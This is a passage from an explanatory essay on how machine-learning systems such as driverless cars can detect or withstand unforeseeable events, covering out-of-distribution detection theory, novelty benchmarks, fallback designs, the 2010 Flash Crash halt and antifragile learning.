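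Suppose a light meter's normal readings so far have been 10, 12 and 15. A reading of 13 might be normal but not have come up yet, or it might occur only when the meter is faulty. The record is the same in both cases, so a detector can't use it to tell which is true. More readings narrow the gaps between recorded values, but some gaps will always remain if the meter can return any value.

Some restrictions make the problem solvable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* assumes that every outlier is at least a distance τ from every possible normal input. A detector can then accept anything closer than τ to a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept an outlier, but it will reject some normal inputs from regions where it has no examples yet. The share of normal inputs it rejects shrinks as the data grow, much like the missing mass in a Good–Turing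 estimate.

Without a minimum distance, learning is still possible if normal inputs and outliers don't overlap and the density of one group can't change too abruptly. It is also possible if the normal inputs have a density and fill a convex region, one without dents or holes, and all outliers lie outside it. With a minimum distance or a smooth density, researchers can say in advance how much data will be enough, but only if they know a limit on the size of the region that normal inputs occupy. With a convex region, they can't say this even if they know that limit.

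Fang and colleagues found another condition for detectors built from a standard type of neural network. If normal inputs and outliers don't overlap, such a detector can learn to tell them apart if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A program could then, in principle, collect every normal input and reject everything else. The airport's photographs meet this condition, because a digital camera records a limited number of brightness levels. But with 256 levels for each of the 120,000 values, the number of possible photographs has about 289,000 digits, so the guarantee doesn't help in practice.

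The minimum distance is also doubtful for real images. A street with the new crossing signal may differ from the same street without it in a few hundred pixels, while a passing cloud changes many thousands. The outlier is then closer to a training photograph than many normal photographs are to one another. Engineers can measure distance between features instead of pixels, but this helps only if the network has a feature that responds to the new signal.

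These theorems concern the worst case. A new kind of signal is not designed to fool a detector, but it may still fool one, as dogs and striped textures have. *A Closer Look* suggests that practical methods may succeed because real data and the usual test sets have convenient properties. That is plausible when outliers differ clearly from normal images in both content and style, a case in which Fang and colleagues say detection can be learned.

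### Broader training, diverse ensembles and outside monitors

Engineers can estimate how well a detector handles novel inputs by withholding some known kinds of unusual input from training and then testing the detector on them. According to the National Academies, the estimate is valid only if the withheld inputs are representative of future novel ones, which nobody can test before the system is in use. This limits the evidence for every proposed improvement to detectors.

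The most promising improvement is training on more classes. Dietterich and Guyer took CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes of everyday things, and picked ten classes at random as known and ten others as novel. A network trained only on the known classes detected the novel ones with an AUROC of 0.76. When they also trained it on the remaining 80 classes, the AUROC rose to 0.89. Under the bell-curve assumption, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the network would catch about half of the novel images instead of a quarter.

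Dietterich and Guyer did not hand-pick the novel classes, which makes the result more convincing. However, those classes came from the same collection as the extra 80 classes. The experiment is good evidence that broad training helps with another everyday object, but weak evidence that it helps with inputs unlike anything in the collection.

Modern models train on far more than 90 classes. Li and colleagues tested models up to DINOv2, which learned from an internet-scale set of images, and agree that such training generally helps. To find out how much remained undetectable, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both normal photographs and outliers, using correct labels that no real detector would have. For outliers resembling ImageNet classes, the classifier's AUROC with DINOv2's features was still below 0.95, and every real detector did worse.

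They call this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong. Their classifier could separate the two groups only with a flat boundary, and a more flexible one might find differences it missed. But a flexible classifier would also need labelled outliers to learn from, and none exist for an unforeseen event.

Another approach is an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. The detector flags an input when the networks disagree about it. Engineers hope the networks will agree where they had plenty of training data and differ elsewhere. Li and colleagues object that disagreement also fades as the networks get more normal data. They demonstrated this with a related method that represents many possible versions of a network's last layer. With more training data, the versions became more alike and detection got worse. Collecting more normal photographs doesn't make strange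 inputs less likely to appear, so it shouldn't lower a measure of strangeness.

The networks in an ensemble may also miss the same inputs. Dietterich and Guyer expect only modest gains unless the members learn different features. In *Handling Black Swan Events in Deep Learning with Diversely Extrapolated Neural Networks* (2020), Wabartha, Durand and colleagues try to make the members differ by adding a term to the training objective that rewards different answers at selected inputs away from the training data. They use "black swan" to mean a rare event that is surprising relative to a model's training data, rather than to what any person expected.

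Requiring the networks to differ at selected inputs addresses a weakness of ordinary ensembles, whose members often make similar predictions far from the data. But a person or procedure has to select those inputs. The method gives good reason to expect disagreement near them. How far that disagreement extends to new inputs unlike any of them depends on how the networks generalise, which was the original problem.

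Hodge and colleagues treat OOD detection as one part of a whole system's safety case, which doesn't have to depend on a single score. The National Academies recommend a novelty detector for each learned component and another detector that checks whether the system is still inside its operating domain. The second kind can use satellite positioning and measurements of light and rain, though it will also make mistakes if it depends on a learned component.

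The system can also tolerate some false alarms, though not one every two seconds, if its responses disrupt driving very little. If a car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies suggest that it slow down and move closer, or turn up its headlights at night, and leave a wide margin around any strange object that might move.

Monitors of the whole system can detect trouble whose cause nobody predicted, as long as it affects something that someone chose to measure. In the San Francisco blackout, a count of the cars waiting for remote help would have shown the backlog, and it would have worked equally well for an earthquake or a software fault.

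The spilled mirrors might get past all of these measures. The camera would record an empty road, which is a very familiar input. The networks in an ensemble would probably all classify the road as clear, and the car's speed and position would look normal until it hit the mirrors.

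## Testing and designing for events that cannot be listed

A test engineer could lay mirrors across a closed track to see what the car does. But she has to think of the event before she can design the test, so she learns little from the result about events that nobody has thought of.

The test can still be useful even though the engineer expects the mirrors. They are new to a car that has never processed such a scene, and they surprise its developers if nobody tells them what is on the track. Researchers have tried several ways to keep test conditions unknown to the system and its developers while measuring how the system responds.

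### Changing the rules of Monopoly

To test how agents handle events that cannot be listed in advance, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had some teams build agents and others invent changes for the agents to face. This was part of its SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-World Novelty). *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes a version from around 2020 that uses Monopoly.

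The developers prepare their agent for the ordinary game. It then plays a tournament of, say, 40 games against three opponents with fixed strategies. The first nine games are normal, and every later game includes some change. The agent has to adapt while it plays, without retraining offline. Its developers know that a change will come, but not what it will be or exactly when. The evaluators compare the agent's win rate before and after the change, and record whether it reports that something is different.

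A small change to a Monopoly board can matter a lot. Normally a player must own both dark blue properties, Boardwalk and Park Place, before building on either. If only Boardwalk turns lime green, its owner can build on it at once, but if both turn lime green, nothing important changes. Another change turned every property green except Boardwalk and Park Place. In many of the demonstration games, two players then each got one of those two and neither would sell. Since each player collects $200 per lap, some games never ended.

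*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) gives an independent evaluator's results for one team's agent in trials of 100 games. The table lists the agent's results for the normal game and for the hardest changes of each type.

| Change | Detection score (%) | Games won (%) | Games won by the best competing agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76 | 64 |
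| New kinds of object | 48 | 29 | 43 |
| New attributes, such as colours or prices | 75 | 62 | 46 |
| New representation, such as a rearranged board | 32 | 82 | 68 |

Detecting a change and coping with it seem to be different abilities. The agent seldom detected a new representation, yet it won more often in those games than in the normal game. It detected new kinds of object more often, but won barely more than 25 per cent of those games, the share expected if all four players were equally good.

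The evaluators use about 45 to 50 changes. They keep the program that generates the changes secret, but not the categories. As Chadwick and colleagues explain, a SAIL-ON working group sorted novelties into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. *NovPhy* (2023), a set of tests of physical reasoning, uses the same levels to cover a wide range of novelties. This makes the tests more thorough, but each surprise then belongs to a category that somebody has already listed.

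Some of the novelties may not be new to the agent. Chadwick and colleagues propose drawing the enemy missile's range from a bell curve, which in the "easy" version has a mean of 50 kilometres. Their example of an agent's world model also sets the limit at 50 kilometres, so half the missiles would have a range the agent already expects.

Every tournament also contains a change, so an agent loses little by constantly checking for one. In ordinary use, important changes are rare, and constant checking is a significant burden.

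### Videos of accidents and pranks

Another approach is to collect surprises that no test author devised. *Black Swan* (Chinchure, Ravi and colleagues, 2024) tests vision-language models, which process images and text together, on 1,655 short clips from a collection of YouTube "fail" videos, including road accidents, pranks and children's mishaps. It divides each clip into a beginning, a surprise and an aftermath.

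In the "Detective" task, a model sees the beginning and aftermath of a clip and has to work out what happened in between. In the "Reporter" task, it sees the whole clip. In both tasks, the model either chooses among three descriptions or judges whether a single one is right. In one clip, a man swings a pillow at a Christmas tree and ornaments fly towards a woman. Without seeing the middle of the clip, every model failed to pick the correct description, in which only the woman falls.

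| Task | Best model (%) | Human (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective, three choices | 65 | 90 | 33 |
| Detective, yes or no | 63 | 85 | 50 |
| Reporter, three choices | 79 | 95 | 33 |
| Reporter, yes or no | 60 | 92 | 50 |

The models date from 2024, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best scores. The human scores come from an expert who answered 150 questions of each type.

Surprise explains only part of the gap. When Chinchure and colleagues gave one model written descriptions of the beginning and aftermath, and notes on how they differed, its accuracy on a sample of Detective questions rose from 59 to 69 per cent. Roughly a third of its shortfall therefore came from failing to see or follow the scenes. GPT-4o did do worse when events were surprising, scoring 57 per cent on questions where the people who wrote the answers had guessed wrongly before seeing the middle, compared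 with 67 per cent on the rest.

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step improved its Detective score but lowered its Reporter score. In one case, it reasoned from what garbage trucks usually do and assumed that the truck would pick up the garbage, but the truck in the video had malfunctioned.

These scores are probably out of date. CogVL's *The 1st BlackSwan Challenge* (2026) invited teams to beat existing models on the same videos by April 2026. CogVL's *BlackSwan Challenge* kept the answers for 828 of the videos hidden, but the events had been on YouTube for years. On a different set of videos, *Perception Test 2026* (2026) reports that the best multiple-choice accuracy rose from 81 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in 2026. That test doesn't focus on surprises, but models that perceive ordinary scenes better should also do better on surprises like the pillow and the tree.

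A larger problem is that the Detective and Reporter tasks test how well a model explains a surprise after seeing the outcome, which people find easy, according to Taleb's third condition. A self-driving car that could explain every accident afterwards might still fail to avoid them. Only the Forecaster task requires a model to predict what will happen next. Human raters scored GPT-4o's answers on that task higher for correctness than human answers (3.7 against 3.4 out of 5), but an answer only had to be plausible.

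### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how AI systems handle unfamiliar environments. Each environment is much like a small video game and comes with no instructions, so the system has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve every environment.

In March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent on a test made up of small games with hidden rules, but newer systems have since done far better. This progress is strong evidence that AI systems can learn unfamiliar rules, but weaker evidence about how they would handle black swans. The individual games may be new, but after March every developer knew what kind of task to expect and could prepare for it. Exploration is also safe in a game, where a wrong move only wastes a turn, but a car can't safely learn what a strange object does by driving into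 it.

None of the three tests can show how often real black swans occur, because none uses a random sample of what will happen. Suppose an agent fails on 5 of 50 hidden novelties. If those 5 turn up every day and the other 45 once a century, it will fail on nearly every novelty it meets. If the frequencies are the other way round, it will almost never fail. Its failure rate on the test is 10 per cent in both cases. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't help either, because it requires draws from the process that produces the events, and these test cases come from a committee, people who upload funny videos, or game designers.

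The tests don't measure harm either. A lost game of Monopoly and a misread video do almost no harm, and the scores don't give more weight to failures that would be disastrous in other settings. The National Academies propose that safety benchmarks divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Developers would then have to keep the total risk below a limit across a range of possible scenario frequencies rather than for a single guess. This is a sensible way to handle unknown frequencies, but it still requires a list of scenarios.

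### Limiting the loss without naming the cause

Some safeguards work without a list of the events they protect against. A fuse melts when the current gets too high, whether the cause is a faulty kettle, a flooded socket or something the electrician never considered. The National Academies use the word *resilience* for a system's ability to perform or recover in conditions that nobody predicted. They find that machine-learning researchers have largely not addressed resilience and have concentrated on performance in expected or slightly unusual conditions.

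The same approach could save a person standing behind the mirrors. Suppose the car has a strip in its bumper that applies the brakes on contact, and the person is 3 metres behind the first mirror. If the car slows by 7 metres per second every second, and we ignore any delay in the brakes, it needs about 2 metres to stop from 20 kilometres an hour and would not reach the person. From 50 kilometres an hour it needs about 14 metres, and would hit the person at about 44 kilometres an hour. The strip therefore works only if the car is also moving slowly, and engineers can adopt both measures without having thought of mirrors.

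The strip is an *independent backup* because whatever causes the camera to misread a scene doesn't affect it. A laser scanner would be a poor backup here because mirrors deflect laser light too.

Installing new software on only part of a fleet limits the harm an unforeseen fault can do, just as a low speed limits the harm one car can do. If a company installs the software on 20 of its 4,000 cars for the first month, a fault that appears within days can strand at most 20 cars. But if that month is in summer, the company will miss a fault that appears only in winter.

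A system also needs a *fallback state*, a condition it can enter when it can't continue safely. The hospital that switched off its sepsis alarm in 2020 had a good one, because its staff could go back to checking patients without the alarm.

When a system should retreat depends on the relative value of success, failure and retreat. In Chadwick and colleagues' simulated air mission, an agent gets 1 point for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for turning back. To get the highest average score, it should continue only if its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If failure scored −9, because the jet and its pilot matter more than the target, it should continue only above 95 per cent. The agent can follow this rule without knowing what has changed, but it needs a reasonable estimate of its chance of success, and a missile with an unexpected range could make that estimate badly wrong.

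An *automatic halt* avoids some of this difficulty by reacting to a measurement, such as a temperature or a price, instead of an estimate of danger.

### Five seconds in May 2010

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 tested such a halt in US financial markets. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and created a feedback loop that wiped out a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the report by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the sequence of events.

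Investors were already nervous that day. At 2.32 p.m. a large investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. These contracts are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The firm used a program designed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. An earlier sale of the same size had taken over five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

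High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and were soon trading them rapidly among themselves. In one period of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The selling program set its target at 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume, regardless of real demand. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands, its target would have been 900. If firms had traded those same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 40,000, its target would have been 3,600. By 2.45 the price had fallen more than 5 per cent in under five minutes, and orders to buy had almost disappeared.

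At 2.45 and 28 seconds, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The software checks whether waiting orders would set off a chain of sales and push the price out of a preset range, without needing to identify who is selling or why. During the pause, selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers appeared. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover, although the selling program kept running until about 2.51.

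The timing suggests that the pause helped, and the regulators thought it did, but buyers might have returned anyway once the price was low enough. The pause did not depend on a correct explanation of the crash, and people still disagree about the cause. In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the regulators' report had not mentioned, with manipulation that the department said had contributed to the crash.

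### Safeguards that fail together

Other halts that afternoon made things worse. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had systems that automatically paused their own trading when prices moved too far. As share prices fell with the futures, many of these systems paused at about the same time. The pauses protected each firm but left some shares with almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60 per cent away from the shares' value moments earlier, some of them at a penny or less.

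Safeguards that look independent can fail together if they react to the same signal, just as one flood can disable both a power station's outside supply and its backup generators. Driverless cars that run the same software share this weakness. A fallback that is safe for one car may block city streets when hundreds use it at once, as happened in San Francisco.

After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. Being able to undo a loss protects strongly against unknown causes, but this is rarely possible outside finance and computing.

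Some systems have no safe state to fall back on. A car can usually pull over, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air and a ventilator can't shut down while a patient depends on it. Designers of such systems have to provide a simpler way to keep operating, such as a basic autopilot or a hand pump, and somebody has to be able to use it. Even a car can stop safely only in the right place, since one that stops because it can't interpret smoke may be next to the fire.

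A system must also detect when it needs the fallback. The National Academies note that safety engineers routinely add safeguards to compensate for weak components, but warn that these may not fully deal with a learned model whose performance has declined or that can't detect when it is outside its design conditions. A bumper strip avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the model's output, but it acts late.

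Frequent halts can also cause accidents. In the earlier example of an OOD detector, only about one alarm in 530,000 warned of a possible accident. If the car stopped at every alarm, and one stop in 100,000 caused another driver to run into it, there would be about five collisions for each possible accident avoided.

A halt can cause the event it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market reached both limits on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the rule. It said the limits had acted like a magnet, because investors hurried to sell before trading stopped. The five-second pause in Chicago was probably too short and too hard to predict to have that effect.

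### Learning from shocks

All of these safeguards aim to keep a system from getting worse. Taleb calls a system *antifragile* if it improves when disturbed, as muscles do after moderate exercise. In *Preparing for Black Swans*, Jin (2024) argues that engineers should try to build antifragile learning systems.

Jin argues that defences against known shocks will eventually meet a shock they weren't built for. A system exposed to many small and varied disturbances may have learned responses that it can adapt to a large new one. Jin would still keep ordinary safeguards, which make it possible to experiment without disaster.

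The formal criterion uses *dynamic regret*, which adds up over T steps how much worse the system did than a series of good actions:

R = Σ ℓₜ(aₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(uₜ)

Here ℓₜ(aₜ) is the loss from the system's action at step t, and ℓₜ(uₜ) is the loss from the comparison action, which may change as the environment changes. V measures the total amount of change. Jin calls a system antifragile if

R = h(V)

where h is never negative, never larger than V, and *strictly concave*, so that each additional unit of change adds less regret than the one before.

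The function h(V) = ln(1 + V) qualifies. With 100 units of change the regret is about 4.6, and with 10,000 units it is about 9.2. The regret per unit has fallen from 0.046 to 0.0009, so the system has learned a lot, but its total regret has doubled. If V can grow without limit, any function that meets these conditions must keep rising. The criterion therefore describes a system that is harmed less and less by each further shock, whereas Taleb meant one that ends up better off.

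The criterion is also hard to meet. Jin grades its difficulty by K, the number of steps for which the best action stays the same. If the best action can change at every step, success would require something like perfect prediction. Jin also discusses proofs that limit what any learner can do. In one, an adversary chooses when the best action changes, and the regret grows at least as fast as √(T(1 + V)), where T is the number of steps and V is the amount of change. If V grows in proportion to T, so does this bound, and the learner does no better per step after a million steps than after a hundred.

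Jin replies that real changes are often less hostile and follow patterns. Suppose a delivery van's best route depends on which of four sets of roads is open, and the routing program loses three hours learning each set. If it can recognise each set after learning it, it loses only 12 hours in total over 1,000 changes. If every change instead produces a new set, it loses 3,000 hours. Jin acknowledges that existing methods fall short when new states keep appearing, and that assuming smooth or predictable change may leave surprises out of the model altogether. The theory is therefore most encouraging about disturbances that recur, which are not black swans for a system that has already learned from them.

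A system must also survive a shock to learn from it. If each shock has a 5 per cent chance of destroying a system, the system has about a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20 shocks and an 8 per cent chance of surviving 50. Jin therefore recommends exposing a system only to failures it can recover from, and suggests using simulations, small trials and records of past accidents. He accepts that deliberate stress may break safety rules in fields such as medicine, and that engineers may not know how much stress is safe. Simulations avoid the danger, but they can contain only disturbances that their programmers thought of or that the program happens to generate.

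One of Jin's examples is bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics. The population becomes stronger because the drug kills the bacteria that can't resist it. Similarly, a robotaxi company may learn from a crash and improve all its other cars overnight, but this doesn't help the people in the crash. It also works only if the event reaches a few cars first, because if every car has the same flaw and meets the event in the same hour, the company can't improve any of them before the damage is done.

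### More unusual data, or less exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues want machine-learning systems to be "unusually robust", and one of their main proposals is to find or create highly unusual training data. They expect a system that has seen more strange situations to handle new ones better. They prefer tests with "wild" changes that cause large drops in accuracy to tests with mild changes. They also suggest simulated worlds in which a system's actions change its environment and create feedback loops. A trading program that had practised in such a world might have learned that volume can rise without new buyers.

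Taleb advises spending less effort on predicting the event and more on limiting the harm it can do. In *The Black Swan* he suggests putting 85 to 90 per cent of one's money in extremely safe investments, such as US Treasury bills, and the rest in very speculative ones. The speculative investments can lose at most 15 per cent of the total, and may gain a great deal. In *Antifragile* he argues that it is much easier to tell whether something is fragile than to predict the event that will break it.

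The average harm from strange events equals the number of encounters multiplied by the chance of failure in each and the harm per failure. Unusual training data can lower the chance of failure. Limits on speed, fleet size or money at stake lower the number of encounters or the harm per failure.

Broader training improved Dietterich and Guyer's detector, which is some evidence for the training approach. A car that has practised with simulated mirrors may also cope better with a flooded road or a glass wall. But nobody can check beforehand how far this extends to events that no one has listed. The improvement may also encourage a company to take more risk. If better training halves the failures per car and the company then expands from 800 cars to 4,000, total failures will rise to two and a half times their previous number.

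Engineers can verify limits on exposure without knowing what will happen. They can measure whether a car ever exceeds 20 kilometres an hour, or count how many cars are in a city. Taleb's method still depends on a judgement about what is safe, since his investor would lose far more than 15 per cent if the US government defaulted on its debts. The limits also make a system less useful. A robotaxi that never exceeds 20 kilometres an hour will lose most of its passengers to human drivers, who have many ordinary accidents.

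Where a single failure could be disastrous, limits on what a system may do should take priority over adding unusual training data, because they don't depend on the model generalising to events that nobody could list and test. The extra data can then make the limits easier to keep. A car that handles more kinds of scene will make fewer unnecessary stops, so its makers will be less tempted to relax a strict rule for stopping.
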